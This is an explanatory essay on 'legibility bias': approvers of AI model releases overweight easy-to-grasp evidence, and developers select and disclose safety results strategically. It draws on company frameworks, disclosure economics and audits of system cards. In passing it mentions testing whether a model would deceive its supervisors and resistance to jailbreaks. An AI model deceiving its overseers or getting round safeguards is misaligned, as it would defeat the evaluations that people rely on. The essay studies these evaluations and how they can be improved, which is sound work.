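# Legibility bias when non-experts judge whether an AI system is safe

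## Who approves AI systems and what makes evidence legible

Legibility bias is the habit of giving evidence more weight than it deserves because it is easy to present or grasp. In AI safety, the concern is with decisions about whether to release a new model to users or keep it in use. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds the AI system, trains the model and collects evidence about whether it is dangerous, such as whether it would deceive the people supervising it or help someone make a biological weapon. The approver, who might be a chief executive, a board, an official or a legislator, then makes the decision.

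Approvers usually know less about the system than the people who built it. A non-expert here is anyone who cannot independently check the evidence in question, whatever they know about other things. The head of an AI company may read training code fluently but be unable to judge a laboratory study of pathogens. Evidence on such a matter might arrive as a single percentage or as eighty pages of heavily qualified findings from a specialist. An approver who favors the percentage because of its format, when they would have learned more from the eighty pages, makes a mistake even if nobody has misled them.

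### Who decides, and what they see

In 2026 the decision to release a model rests mostly with the company that made it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. These rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues critique it, and the two executives receive both the report and the critique. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the same documents after the decision. The policy requires their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models already pose.

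Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Leadership can act without the panel, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong the board's check is in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote in September that the board's safety committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would include halting a release.

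Every model covered by OpenAI's framework first goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests whose scores the company compares with thresholds it fixed in advance. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, follow if OpenAI's panel asks for them. When no score crosses its threshold, the panel may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI acknowledges that the scores are proxies, and it asks the panel to judge the evidence as a whole, including how sound the tests were. Running the quicker tests first is sensible, but it allows the panel to clear a model on its scores alone, before anyone has gathered the slower evidence.

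Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the body that accepts the remaining risk only as "the appropriate governance function", though Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

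Government officials see much less, and mostly what developers give them. A June 2026 US executive order offers security agencies an early look at new models, but the scheme is voluntary and the order itself gives no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. California and the European Union have legal requirements, and officials there can read documents that companies write to show how they comply. OpenAI published one such document in May 2026.

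Legislators set rules for AI models in general and rarely rule on a single one. They work from testimony, staff briefings, press coverage and whatever developers have made public. Customers such as hospitals and banks decide whether to approve a system for their own use, typically after watching a sales demonstration and looking at published scores and security certificates.

### System cards and safety cases

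Much of what outsiders know about a model's safety comes from its system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), the developer's public report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers generally publish one with each major release. A card is largely a collection of findings, and readers have to work out how far those findings show that the model is safe. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for its Risk Reports, which overlap a lot with its system cards but add an overall assessment of risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. They come out every three to six months rather than with every model. The public version may be redacted, but at least 200 employees see the full one.

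A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four components: an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. The objective might be that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand deaths. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to the decision-maker. The document has to explain why the evidence is enough, so test results or a list of good practices the developer followed do not qualify on their own. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before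 external release once a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks severe harm becomes possible without safeguards.

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing did the same after their own disasters. They also concede that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking, and that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks right on its face. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 described how preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Buhl and colleagues report a related criticism, that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because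 an adequate one is very hard to write and very hard to review. Safety cases may not cure legibility bias either, because a clear argument with numbered claims and a tidy diagram is itself easy to grasp, and an approver can be won over by the tidiness.

### Two separate properties

Legible evidence is easy for an approver to read, compare and repeat to others. Evidence is informative if its result is much more likely when the system is safe than when it is unsafe, or the reverse. Legibility depends on the reader, so a virologist may easily follow a report that is opaque to a board. How informative a result is depends on the question being asked. The same test score can settle whether a model knows chemistry but provide almost no evidence about whether it will lie.

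The usual measure of informativeness is the likelihood ratio: the probability of a result if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 carries no information, since the result was equally likely either way. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the more the result should move the approver. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

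odds of safe to unsafe after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Evidence can have either property without the other. A live demonstration sometimes has both. If a tester sits down in front of the board and within ten minutes gets the model to write out working instructions for a nerve agent, everybody in the room understands what happened, and it would hardly ever happen with sound safeguards. (A rehearsed demonstration in which the model politely declines is just as easy to follow and tells the board almost nothing, because a badly protected model could do the same.)

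A certificate is legible but uninformative on most questions about a model's behaviour. OpenAI says its security practices align with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which outside auditors use to check how a company protects its systems and data. Such audits help in judging whether thieves could copy the model, but not whether the model would help a terrorist who asked.

Like a certificate, a refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) is easy for non-experts to understand but is often weak evidence of safety. A model might decline 99% of bluntly worded harmful requests even if a determined attacker could persuade it to comply within an afternoon. Google DeepMind pairs the refusal rate with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards, and the two measures together are much more informative than the refusal rate alone.

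Benchmark scores, meaning results on a fixed set of test questions, may or may not help an approver judge whether a model is safe. A very low score on practical virology is good evidence that a model cannot help much with a pathogen, provided the testers drew out its full ability. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the score is high, the approver loses that reassurance and still doesn't know whether the safeguards work.

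An expert's long investigation is the standard example of evidence that is informative but illegible. The expert spends weeks probing a model and following up odd behaviour, then reaches a judgement that depends on dozens of small observations. That judgement may not include a number that a chief executive could repeat to the board.

Illegible evidence can also be worthless, so the difficulty of assessing a result is no sign of its value. For example, researchers might report an interpretability result (a finding about the computations inside a model) showing that a pattern of internal activity they associate with deception stayed inactive throughout testing. Few approvers could assess this result. If the pattern is just as likely to stay inactive in models that deceive as in models that don't, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an approver loses nothing by ignoring the result. Other interpretability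 results may be much more informative.

### Where the word comes from

This sense of "legible" goes back to the political scientist James C. Scott, whose 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify the societies they rule so that officials can read them from a distance. His 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, returns to the argument with the example of a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells them where it goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher needs a name that identifies only one road, so it is labeled Route 77 on state maps.

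Legibility has real uses. A standard road name, for example, helps an ambulance find an injured person. Scott worried about what the simplification leaves out. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to treat the forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They then replanted it in straight rows of spruce or pine of the same age, which made the timber easier to count. Yields were steady for nearly a century, until the new forest had exhausted the soil built up by the old one and went into steep decline. An audit based on timber yields would have approved the scheme for decades. Measuring something can also change it. When French officials taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them.

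The part of the Cato Unbound essay most relevant to AI approval describes how an outsider in a community he cannot read needs a "local tracker" to show him around and, having no other guidance, is open to manipulation by that tracker. An approver who works through a technical investigation with help from the developer's own staff is in much the same position. The parallel is limited because Scott's officials had the power to reshape the landscape into a form they could read, whereas most AI approvers take the evidence in the form the developer supplies. Scott also chose his cases because they went wrong, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

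"Legibility bias" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Others in AI safety use "legible" in different ways. The writer Wei Dai applies it to safety problems rather than to evidence. Anthropic uses it approvingly, for "legible demonstrations" that developers are putting safety first, which rivals could recognise and match instead of racing to the bottom on safety.

Legibility bias is distinct from both lying about scores and regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. It can operate even when every number a developer reports is true. Replacing a captured official with a disinterested one ends the capture, but the new official may still prefer the bar chart to the eighty-page document.

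### How much discount is reasonable

Not every preference for simple evidence is a bias. An approver who cannot interpret a piece of evidence well should give it less weight. A worked example, in which all figures are illustrative, shows how much less.

Suppose 1,000 systems are awaiting approval and 200 of them are unsafe, so before any testing, each has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Test A, a simple automated check, passes 95% of safe systems and 85% of unsafe ones. Investigation B, which is long and technical, finds no problems in 70% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones.

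| What the approver learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 18.3% |
| B: clean, with no misreading | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 6.7% |
| B: seems clean to an approver who misreads it 30% of the time | 58% | 38% | 1.53 | 14.1% |

Of the 930 systems that pass A, 760 are safe and 170 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only slightly, from 20% to 18.3%. A fail is more informative. Only 40 safe and 30 unsafe systems fail A, so a fail raises the chance to 43%. How informative a test is therefore depends on its result. For B, 560 safe and 40 unsafe systems pass, so a pass lowers the chance to 6.7%.

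Suppose the approver gets B's result backwards 30% of the time. Of the 200 unsafe systems, 40 are clean, and the approver correctly sees 28 of those as clean. The approver also mistakes 48 of the other 160 for clean, so 76 unsafe systems look clean. The same calculation gives 464 safe systems that look clean, so 76 of the 540 systems that look clean, or 14.1%, are unsafe. It is therefore rational for an approver with this error rate to discount a result that looks clean, and to put the chance that the system is unsafe at 14.1% rather than the 6.7% that is right for an expert reader.

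The bias is whatever goes beyond it. An approver who ignores B and stays at 20% misses a justified reduction of about six percentage points. One who sees a pass on A and drops to 10% has gone eight points lower than the test justifies. These errors count as legibility bias only if they happened because some evidence was easier to grasp. Someone who stays at 20% because they suspect the developer of pressuring the investigators is discounting B for a different reason, and may be right.

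B is still the better evidence even when the approver makes this many mistakes reading it, since 14.1% is lower than 18.3%. A pass on A would be more informative only if the approver misread B more than about 45% of the time, which is close to chance. Real approvers do not know their own error rate.

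## How developers choose which safety evidence to produce and show

An approver who reads every result correctly can still misjudge a system's safety if the developer chose which results to send. Developers decide what to test and what to report, and they usually want approval. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, company managers and drug makers in mind, and their first result was surprisingly reassuring.

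### When silence gives bad news away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. The salesman can leave data out but can't falsify it, perhaps because the buyer could check by trying the product. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by showing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

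Developers may publish their test results even when no law requires it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose ten developers have each run the same safety test and got ten different scores, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). The approver knows this but doesn't know who got which score. If nobody publishes, the approver treats every system as average, a 5.5. The five developers who scored 6 or higher therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the remaining scores average 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish too. The last three scores average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, followed by the developer with a 2. The developer with a 1 can stay silent, but the approver can infer its score.

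Unravelling requires that the approver can verify a published score, knows that every developer has one, and understands what it means. Milgrom assumes that the buyer understands every signal, whether it is experimental data, a financial report or a satellite photograph. Without extra assumptions, "the form that a signal takes is theoretically irrelevant". Legibility bias can't arise in such a model, because the buyer extracts all the information from any format.

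The requirement that the approver knows the evidence exists is also strong. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considered information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye argued that managers can withhold a forecast because investors can't be sure they have one. Jung and Kwon developed the point in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

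If the example also includes ten developers who never ran the test, and whose systems would also have averaged 5.5, the approver can't tell them apart from developers who ran it and withheld the result. Developers with scores of 1 to 4 can now withhold them without being identified. The fourteen systems without published scores average 4.6, so a developer with a 4 does better by withholding it and one with a 5 does better by publishing. The approver is right about these fourteen on average but can't pick out the four with bad results. The approver also underrates the ten untested systems, at 4.6 instead of 5.5.

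The unravelling also stops when the approver can't interpret the evidence. An approver who often misreads technical reports will give a developer only partial credit for a long investigation that finds no problems, and a developer who expects this may decide that the investigation isn't worth months of specialists' time. Once developers of safe systems stop producing such reports, developers with something to hide can leave them out without raising suspicion.

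### Three passes out of how many?

Selection can make true results very misleading. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each of which a safe system passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The developer then shows the approver three passes. (All the figures are illustrative.)

An approver who takes the three passes at face value multiplies the likelihood ratios:

(0.8 / 0.3)³ ≈ 19

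The developer had ten attempts at getting three passes. A safe system almost always gets three passes in ten attempts, and an unsafe one does so 62% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.62, or 1.6. If the chance that the system was unsafe was 20% before the tests, it is now 13.4%. Someone who didn't account for the ten attempts would calculate 1.3%.

The number of attempts makes an enormous difference:

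| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least three | Likelihood ratio of "here are three passes" | Chance unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 19 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 16% | 5.8 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 62% | 1.6 | 13.4% |
| 20 | 96% | 1.04 | 19.4% |

These figures assume the developer shows three passes whenever it has at least three, perhaps because the summary slide has room for only three results. If the approver knows there were ten tests and that the developer would have shown every pass, Milgrom's logic applies again. The other seven must be failures, and the chance that the system is unsafe is nearly 99%. The same three passes can therefore lead to an estimate of 1.3%, 13.4% or nearly 99%, depending on what the approver knows about the missing results.

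Developers of safe systems therefore have a lot to gain from proving how many tests they ran. A typical safe system passes eight of the ten, and an approver who sees all ten results should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 0.1%. That is far better for the developer than showing three passes without proving how many tests they ran, although two visible failures may look worse to a board.

An honest team can still select its evidence. It might drop only tests that seem broken, but look harder for faults in the tests the model failed. Real safety tests are also rarely independent. A model that declines one set of harmful requests will probably decline a similar set, so three passes may be worth much less than 19 even if nobody selected them.

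Limits on how developers can select evidence would help. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a sender who sees a sequence of good and bad signals and may cut the sequence short but not choose individual results from it. In equilibrium, the sender discloses the sequence at least up to the last point where the surplus of good signals over bad is largest, which generally includes some bad signals.

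In practice, evaluators may not make the right correction. Cotton (2017) commented on a laboratory experiment in which researchers could manipulate what an evaluator saw, noting that the researchers often but not always played the intuitive strategy and that the evaluators didn't always behave in a sophisticated way. In theory, the researchers' ability to manipulate could have benefited a sophisticated evaluator, but it did not appear to improve payoffs in the experiment.

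Drug regulation has dealt with the same problem. Merck faced allegations that it had withheld evidence for years about the side effects of its painkiller Vioxx, and it paid more than $4.8 billion to settle complaints, according to an early draft of *Research and the Approval Process* by Henry and Ottaviani (2014). Congress created a public register of clinical trials in 1997 and widened it in 2007. If companies register trials before the results are in, outsiders can see how many trials they attempted. The draft also describes earlier work by Henry in which secrecy hurts the companies themselves, because when the regulator can't see how much research a firm has done, the firm has to run extra tests to show that it isn't hiding anything.

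### How rewards for scores change a team's work

Developers also choose which evidence to produce, since a safety team has limited time. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A simplified version shows the main effect.

A safety team has H hours. It spends *a* hours on automated tests, which produce a score that management can see, and *b* hours on open-ended investigation, which doesn't. The team cares about doing both well, to a degree *m*, but each further hour on the same task is worth a little less to it than the last. Management adds a reward *r* for each hour's worth of progress on the score. The team's payoff is

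(m + r)a + mb − a²/2 − b²/2, where a + b = H

At the best split, the last hour is worth the same on either task, so m + r − a = m − b. It follows that a − b = r, and therefore

a = (H + r)/2 and b = (H − r)/2

In a 40-hour week with no reward, the team spends 20 hours on each task. With a reward of 20, it spends 30 hours on the scores and 10 on the investigation, and with a reward of 40, it stops investigating. It does so without being told to, and its members care about the investigation just as much as before. If the investigation was the more informative task, the approver now has worse evidence, even though the scores are better.

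Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best by paying a flat wage, even for a task it could measure well. Another option is to divide the work, giving strong incentives to people with measurable tasks and a salary to the others. For a safety team, this would mean keeping investigators' pay and promotion separate from test scores.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If automated tests turn up odd behaviour that investigators would otherwise have missed, a reward for running them can make the investigation more productive, and the team may choose to do more of both. The team may also work longer hours in response to a reward. OpenAI's internal safety panel gets deep dives only when it asks for them, so the automated tests are the part of the work it can always use to judge the team. The algebra can't establish how far safety teams have actually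 shifted their time in response.

### When the developer stops testing

The published version, *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), is mainly about when a company stops looking for more results, and no longer about hidden ones. An "informer", such as a drug company, pays for the research. Everyone sees each result as it arrives and updates a shared estimate of whether the product is good. The informer profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the "evaluator" gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Research continues until the estimate is high enough for the evaluator to approve, or so low that the informer gives up.

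Suppose an approver gains 1 unit by approving a safe AI system and loses 9 by approving an unsafe one. Approving a system is then worthwhile if it has at least a 90% chance of being safe. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and, for simplicity, that research is free and instant. If the developer may make only one request, which the approver can only accept or refuse, it will test each system until the estimated chance that it is safe reaches 90%, and then stop. All 800 safe systems are approved, but so are about 89 unsafe ones. The approver gains 800 from the safe systems and loses about 800 on the unsafe ones. Although all the research was genuine and public, the approver does no better than if it had rejected every system.

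Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two that give the evaluator more power, and loosely match each to a period of US drug regulation.

| Arrangement | Estimate needed for approval | When the developer gives up on a doubtful product | Rough parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes one request, which the approver accepts or refuses | Lowest | Latest | Doctors' council that screened drugs from 1905 |
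| Approver commits to a standard in advance | Higher | Earlier | After the 1962 drug amendments |
| Approver can keep asking for more, with no commitment | Highest | Earliest | After the 1938 drug law |

An approver who can keep asking for more research will, because the developer pays for it. The developer foresees a long and expensive process and abandons doubtful products sooner, including some that would have turned out well. An approver who can commit to a standard in advance does better by promising to be a little more lenient, so that the developer finds it worthwhile to continue. Both sides prefer this to having an approver who can't commit.

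If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment also gives the best result overall, because the evaluator learns the truth and makes no mistakes. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that the single request is better for the two sides together, because it loses fewer good products. That finding may not carry over to AI. Their total includes only the payoffs of the informer and the evaluator, so it counts harm to other people only as far as the evaluator cares about them. An executive deciding on a release might not count most of the harm from a model that helped someone make a pathogen. On the other hand, a developer that expected lawsuits or ruin after a disaster would be less keen to push a doubtful system through than the informer in the model, who profits from approval whether the product is good or bad.

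The number of tests matters here too. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the outcome would be the same if the informer saw the results in private and could prove them later, as long as the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted.

When an AI company approves its own model, the same organisation pays for the research and makes the decision. This resembles the problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in 1945, which Henry and Ottaviani used as the basis for their model. However, their benchmark decision-maker adds up everyone's payoffs, while a company mainly considers its own. Staff may still have to persuade an executive, so the same game can occur inside the company. Thresholds that a company writes down before testing look like a commitment, but a weak one if the company can change them after seeing the results.

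*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before applying for approval. The regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard, and the approved products are often only just good enough. The model predicts that bad products approved after a short development period will more often come from large firms, for whom experiments are cheap, and that those approved after a long one will more often come from small firms. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for these predictions in about 25 years of approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The data are observational, and unlike most AI developers, the firms faced a regulator that could block their products from sale.

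### Handing the decision to someone stricter

Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, argues that a political leader can gain from delegating a decision to an agency even without the usual reason for doing so, which is that the agency knows more. Even if she understands the evidence just as well as the agency does, she is too easy to satisfy. If a company can take its evidence straight to her, it will produce just enough to change her mind, and once she has seen it she can't credibly insist on more.

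In the same example of 1,000 systems, the leader approves a system if she is at least 90% confident that it is safe. Tai's company chooses how accurate a test to pay for, and the test labels each system safe or unsafe. An accuracy of about 69% is enough for a "safe" result to raise her confidence to 90%. With that test she approves 554 safe systems and 62 unsafe ones, and her gains and losses cancel out. If she instead hands the decision to an agency that worries more about unsafe systems and requires 94% confidence, the company needs a test that is 80% accurate. The agency then approves 640 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, a net gain of 280 by the leader's own reckoning. She benefits from the agency's greater caution because it makes the company pay for a more accurate test.

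If the agency is too strict, however, the company decides that the research isn't worth the cost and does none, and the agency rejects everything. The best agency in Tai's model has the highest standard that the company is still willing to meet. Henry and Ottaviani's approver faces the same constraint and lowers its standard a little to keep the research going. In both models, the ideal standard is above the level at which approval first becomes worthwhile and below the level at which the developer gives up. Finding it requires some idea of what testing costs the developer, which an outsider may not have.

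Tai also considers a leader who keeps the final decision but hears only from the agency. This arrangement captures all the gains of full delegation and avoids most of the losses when the agency turns out to be a poor choice, but the leader must refuse to look at what the company wants to show her. Tai's example is Congress, which generally leaves the FDA to examine clinical trials rather than reading the results itself. A board could copy this arrangement by having a strict safety committee examine the evidence and turning down the developer's own presentation, however clear it was.

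### Flooding the regulator

Too much evidence can also be a danger. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes "information capture", which means gaining control over a regulation through excessive information. Its main example is pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The law requires the agency to consider everything that anyone submits. Courts limit the length of appeal briefs, but the agency can't limit comments on a rule, and it has to spend the time reading them. Companies with technical staff and lawyers can keep participating for years, while public interest groups drop out because they run out of money or can no longer explain to donors what is at stake.

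This can happen even if no official is corrupt and the companies don't intend it. Officials who are short of time may even be relieved to let industry draft the rule. Flooding an agency with technical detail may also make a single reassuring score more influential, since an official who can't get through the detail has more reason to rely on whatever is easy to grasp.

If information capture were happening in US AI policy, one might expect companies' submissions to cite many technical sources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) covers 2,664 public comments in 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses to proposed rules and requests for information. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations, then compared how much different kinds of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

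In their public comments, businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as much as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which usually represent the same industries, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so firms may have left some of the heavier work to them. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

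That counts against a simple version of Wagner's prediction, but the test is narrow. Wagner objects to the volume of information, and a comparison at equal length removes much of the difference in volume. Businesses were also the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments. A company can overwhelm an agency with its own engineering data without citing anyone. Tran and colleagues also excluded appended reports, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Wagner's account includes meetings, telephone calls and threats of litigation, which would not appear in a docket of written comments. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the citations influenced regulators, because many dockets had not yet led to a rule.

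Rulemaking also differs from model approval because anyone can comment on a proposed rule, and a university that disagrees with a company can cite published research that supports its position. When an approver decides whether to release a particular model, most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests of a system that few others have examined, so a university has less evidence to cite. Outside testers with access to the model could supply some of the missing evidence.

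## What AI companies' safety reports contain and leave out

Developers decide what goes into their system cards. To interpret a score, readers need to know how difficult the questions were, how hard the testers tried to get good answers out of the model, and what score would have worried the company. Several groups of researchers have checked how often developers supply these details.

### Grading a report with STREAM

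*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The first version applies to benchmarks and has 28 criteria. On each one, a developer scores 0 for reporting less than the "minimum", 0.5 for reporting the minimum, and 1 for also reporting the further details required for "full credit". At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because human and automatic marking call for different explanations.

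| Topic | Criteria | Example of what the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability | Without this, a score has little meaning |
| Test design and marking | 9 | Number and format of the questions, and who wrote the answer key | Format affects difficulty, and a faulty key distorts the score |
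| Drawing out the model's ability | 3 | Which safeguards were active, and what prompts and tools the model had | A half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless |
| Results | 3 | Average and best scores, with a margin of error | One dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did on the same questions | A score of 60% could be far above or far below an expert's |
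| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the developer's conclusion | It makes it harder to move the goalposts afterwards |

The criterion about which scores count as evidence comes close to requiring a likelihood ratio. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells an outside body, before testing, how it will interpret the result. The developer will treat a score below 60%, about what a science undergraduate would get, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at fixing failed laboratory procedures, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% will be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and will lead to more testing. A system card that reported only a score of 55% would leave out the threshold and reasoning that readers need to interpret it.

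Another of their invented examples shows why the effort put into a test matters. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With extra supporting software, a larger allowance of time and text, and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. If the developer had set its limit at 60%, the model would have been cleared on the first result but not on the second.

STREAM's criteria also cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases the team had only hours or days. A board member can understand what that means without knowing any biology, so this is one of the few criteria that are both legible and useful to a non-expert.

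### Three system cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these cards partly because the cards were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the write-up separately, then all three settled any disagreements and sent the grades to the companies for comment.

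OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its write-up of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best write-up met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. Each company reported some things the others left out, so a developer that combined the best practices of all three companies would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met eight.

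No card met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. The last omission is especially awkward because good results are hard for an approver to judge if the developer can't say what bad ones would have looked like.

OpenAI's card for o3 shows how much a missing detail can matter. It reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. The earlier model o1 had the same score. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would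 conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so it could no longer show an improvement.

OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so this was not a case of concealment. Both scores of 59% were correct. The card did not include a warning that the easier format might hide a difference, and few non-experts would have known to ask for one.

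The Gemini card had a different gap, because Google DeepMind compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. A reader could see that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of that test. Both descriptions fit the same results, but a board told that the model is at least as good as a specialist would probably have a quite different discussion from one told that it is somewhat better than last year's model.

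Three cards from one spring are a small sample, and the graders had helped write the standard. They said reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Their overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time.

### The fall in the Transparency Index

A much broader audit seems to point the other way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power and effects on society as well as safety tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

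Although that drop is easy to quote, it is hard to interpret because the researchers changed their method for the 2025 edition. They revised the indicators substantially, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, and many made facts public for the first time by doing so. In 2025 several did not, and the researchers had to search for information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic. The average had risen to 58 in 2024 from 37 in 2023, when companies submitted nothing. Much of that rise came from the change in method, and some of the 2025 fall may also have come from that year's changes.

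Some of the fall in scores was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers in 2025, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it then stopped. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though these comparisons also involve two different sets of indicators. The fall is consistent with the impression that safety test write-ups have improved, since most of the index covers other topics.

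Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish test results for a wide range of abilities and risks, but with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap can invalidate a safety result, because a model trained on the same harmful requests that testers later use may refuse all of them and still answer one it has never seen.

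### A complete report of a weak test

Both audits score disclosure, and an approver can misuse these scores like any others. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it thoroughly.

Suppose one developer gives its model an easy multiple-choice quiz and meets all 23 applicable STREAM criteria. Another runs a controlled trial, in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, and describes it in two paragraphs. The trial may be much better evidence about whether the model would help a novice, but the first version of STREAM doesn't cover such trials, so the second developer gets no credit for it. An approver who compared the two companies' STREAM scores would favor the first developer.

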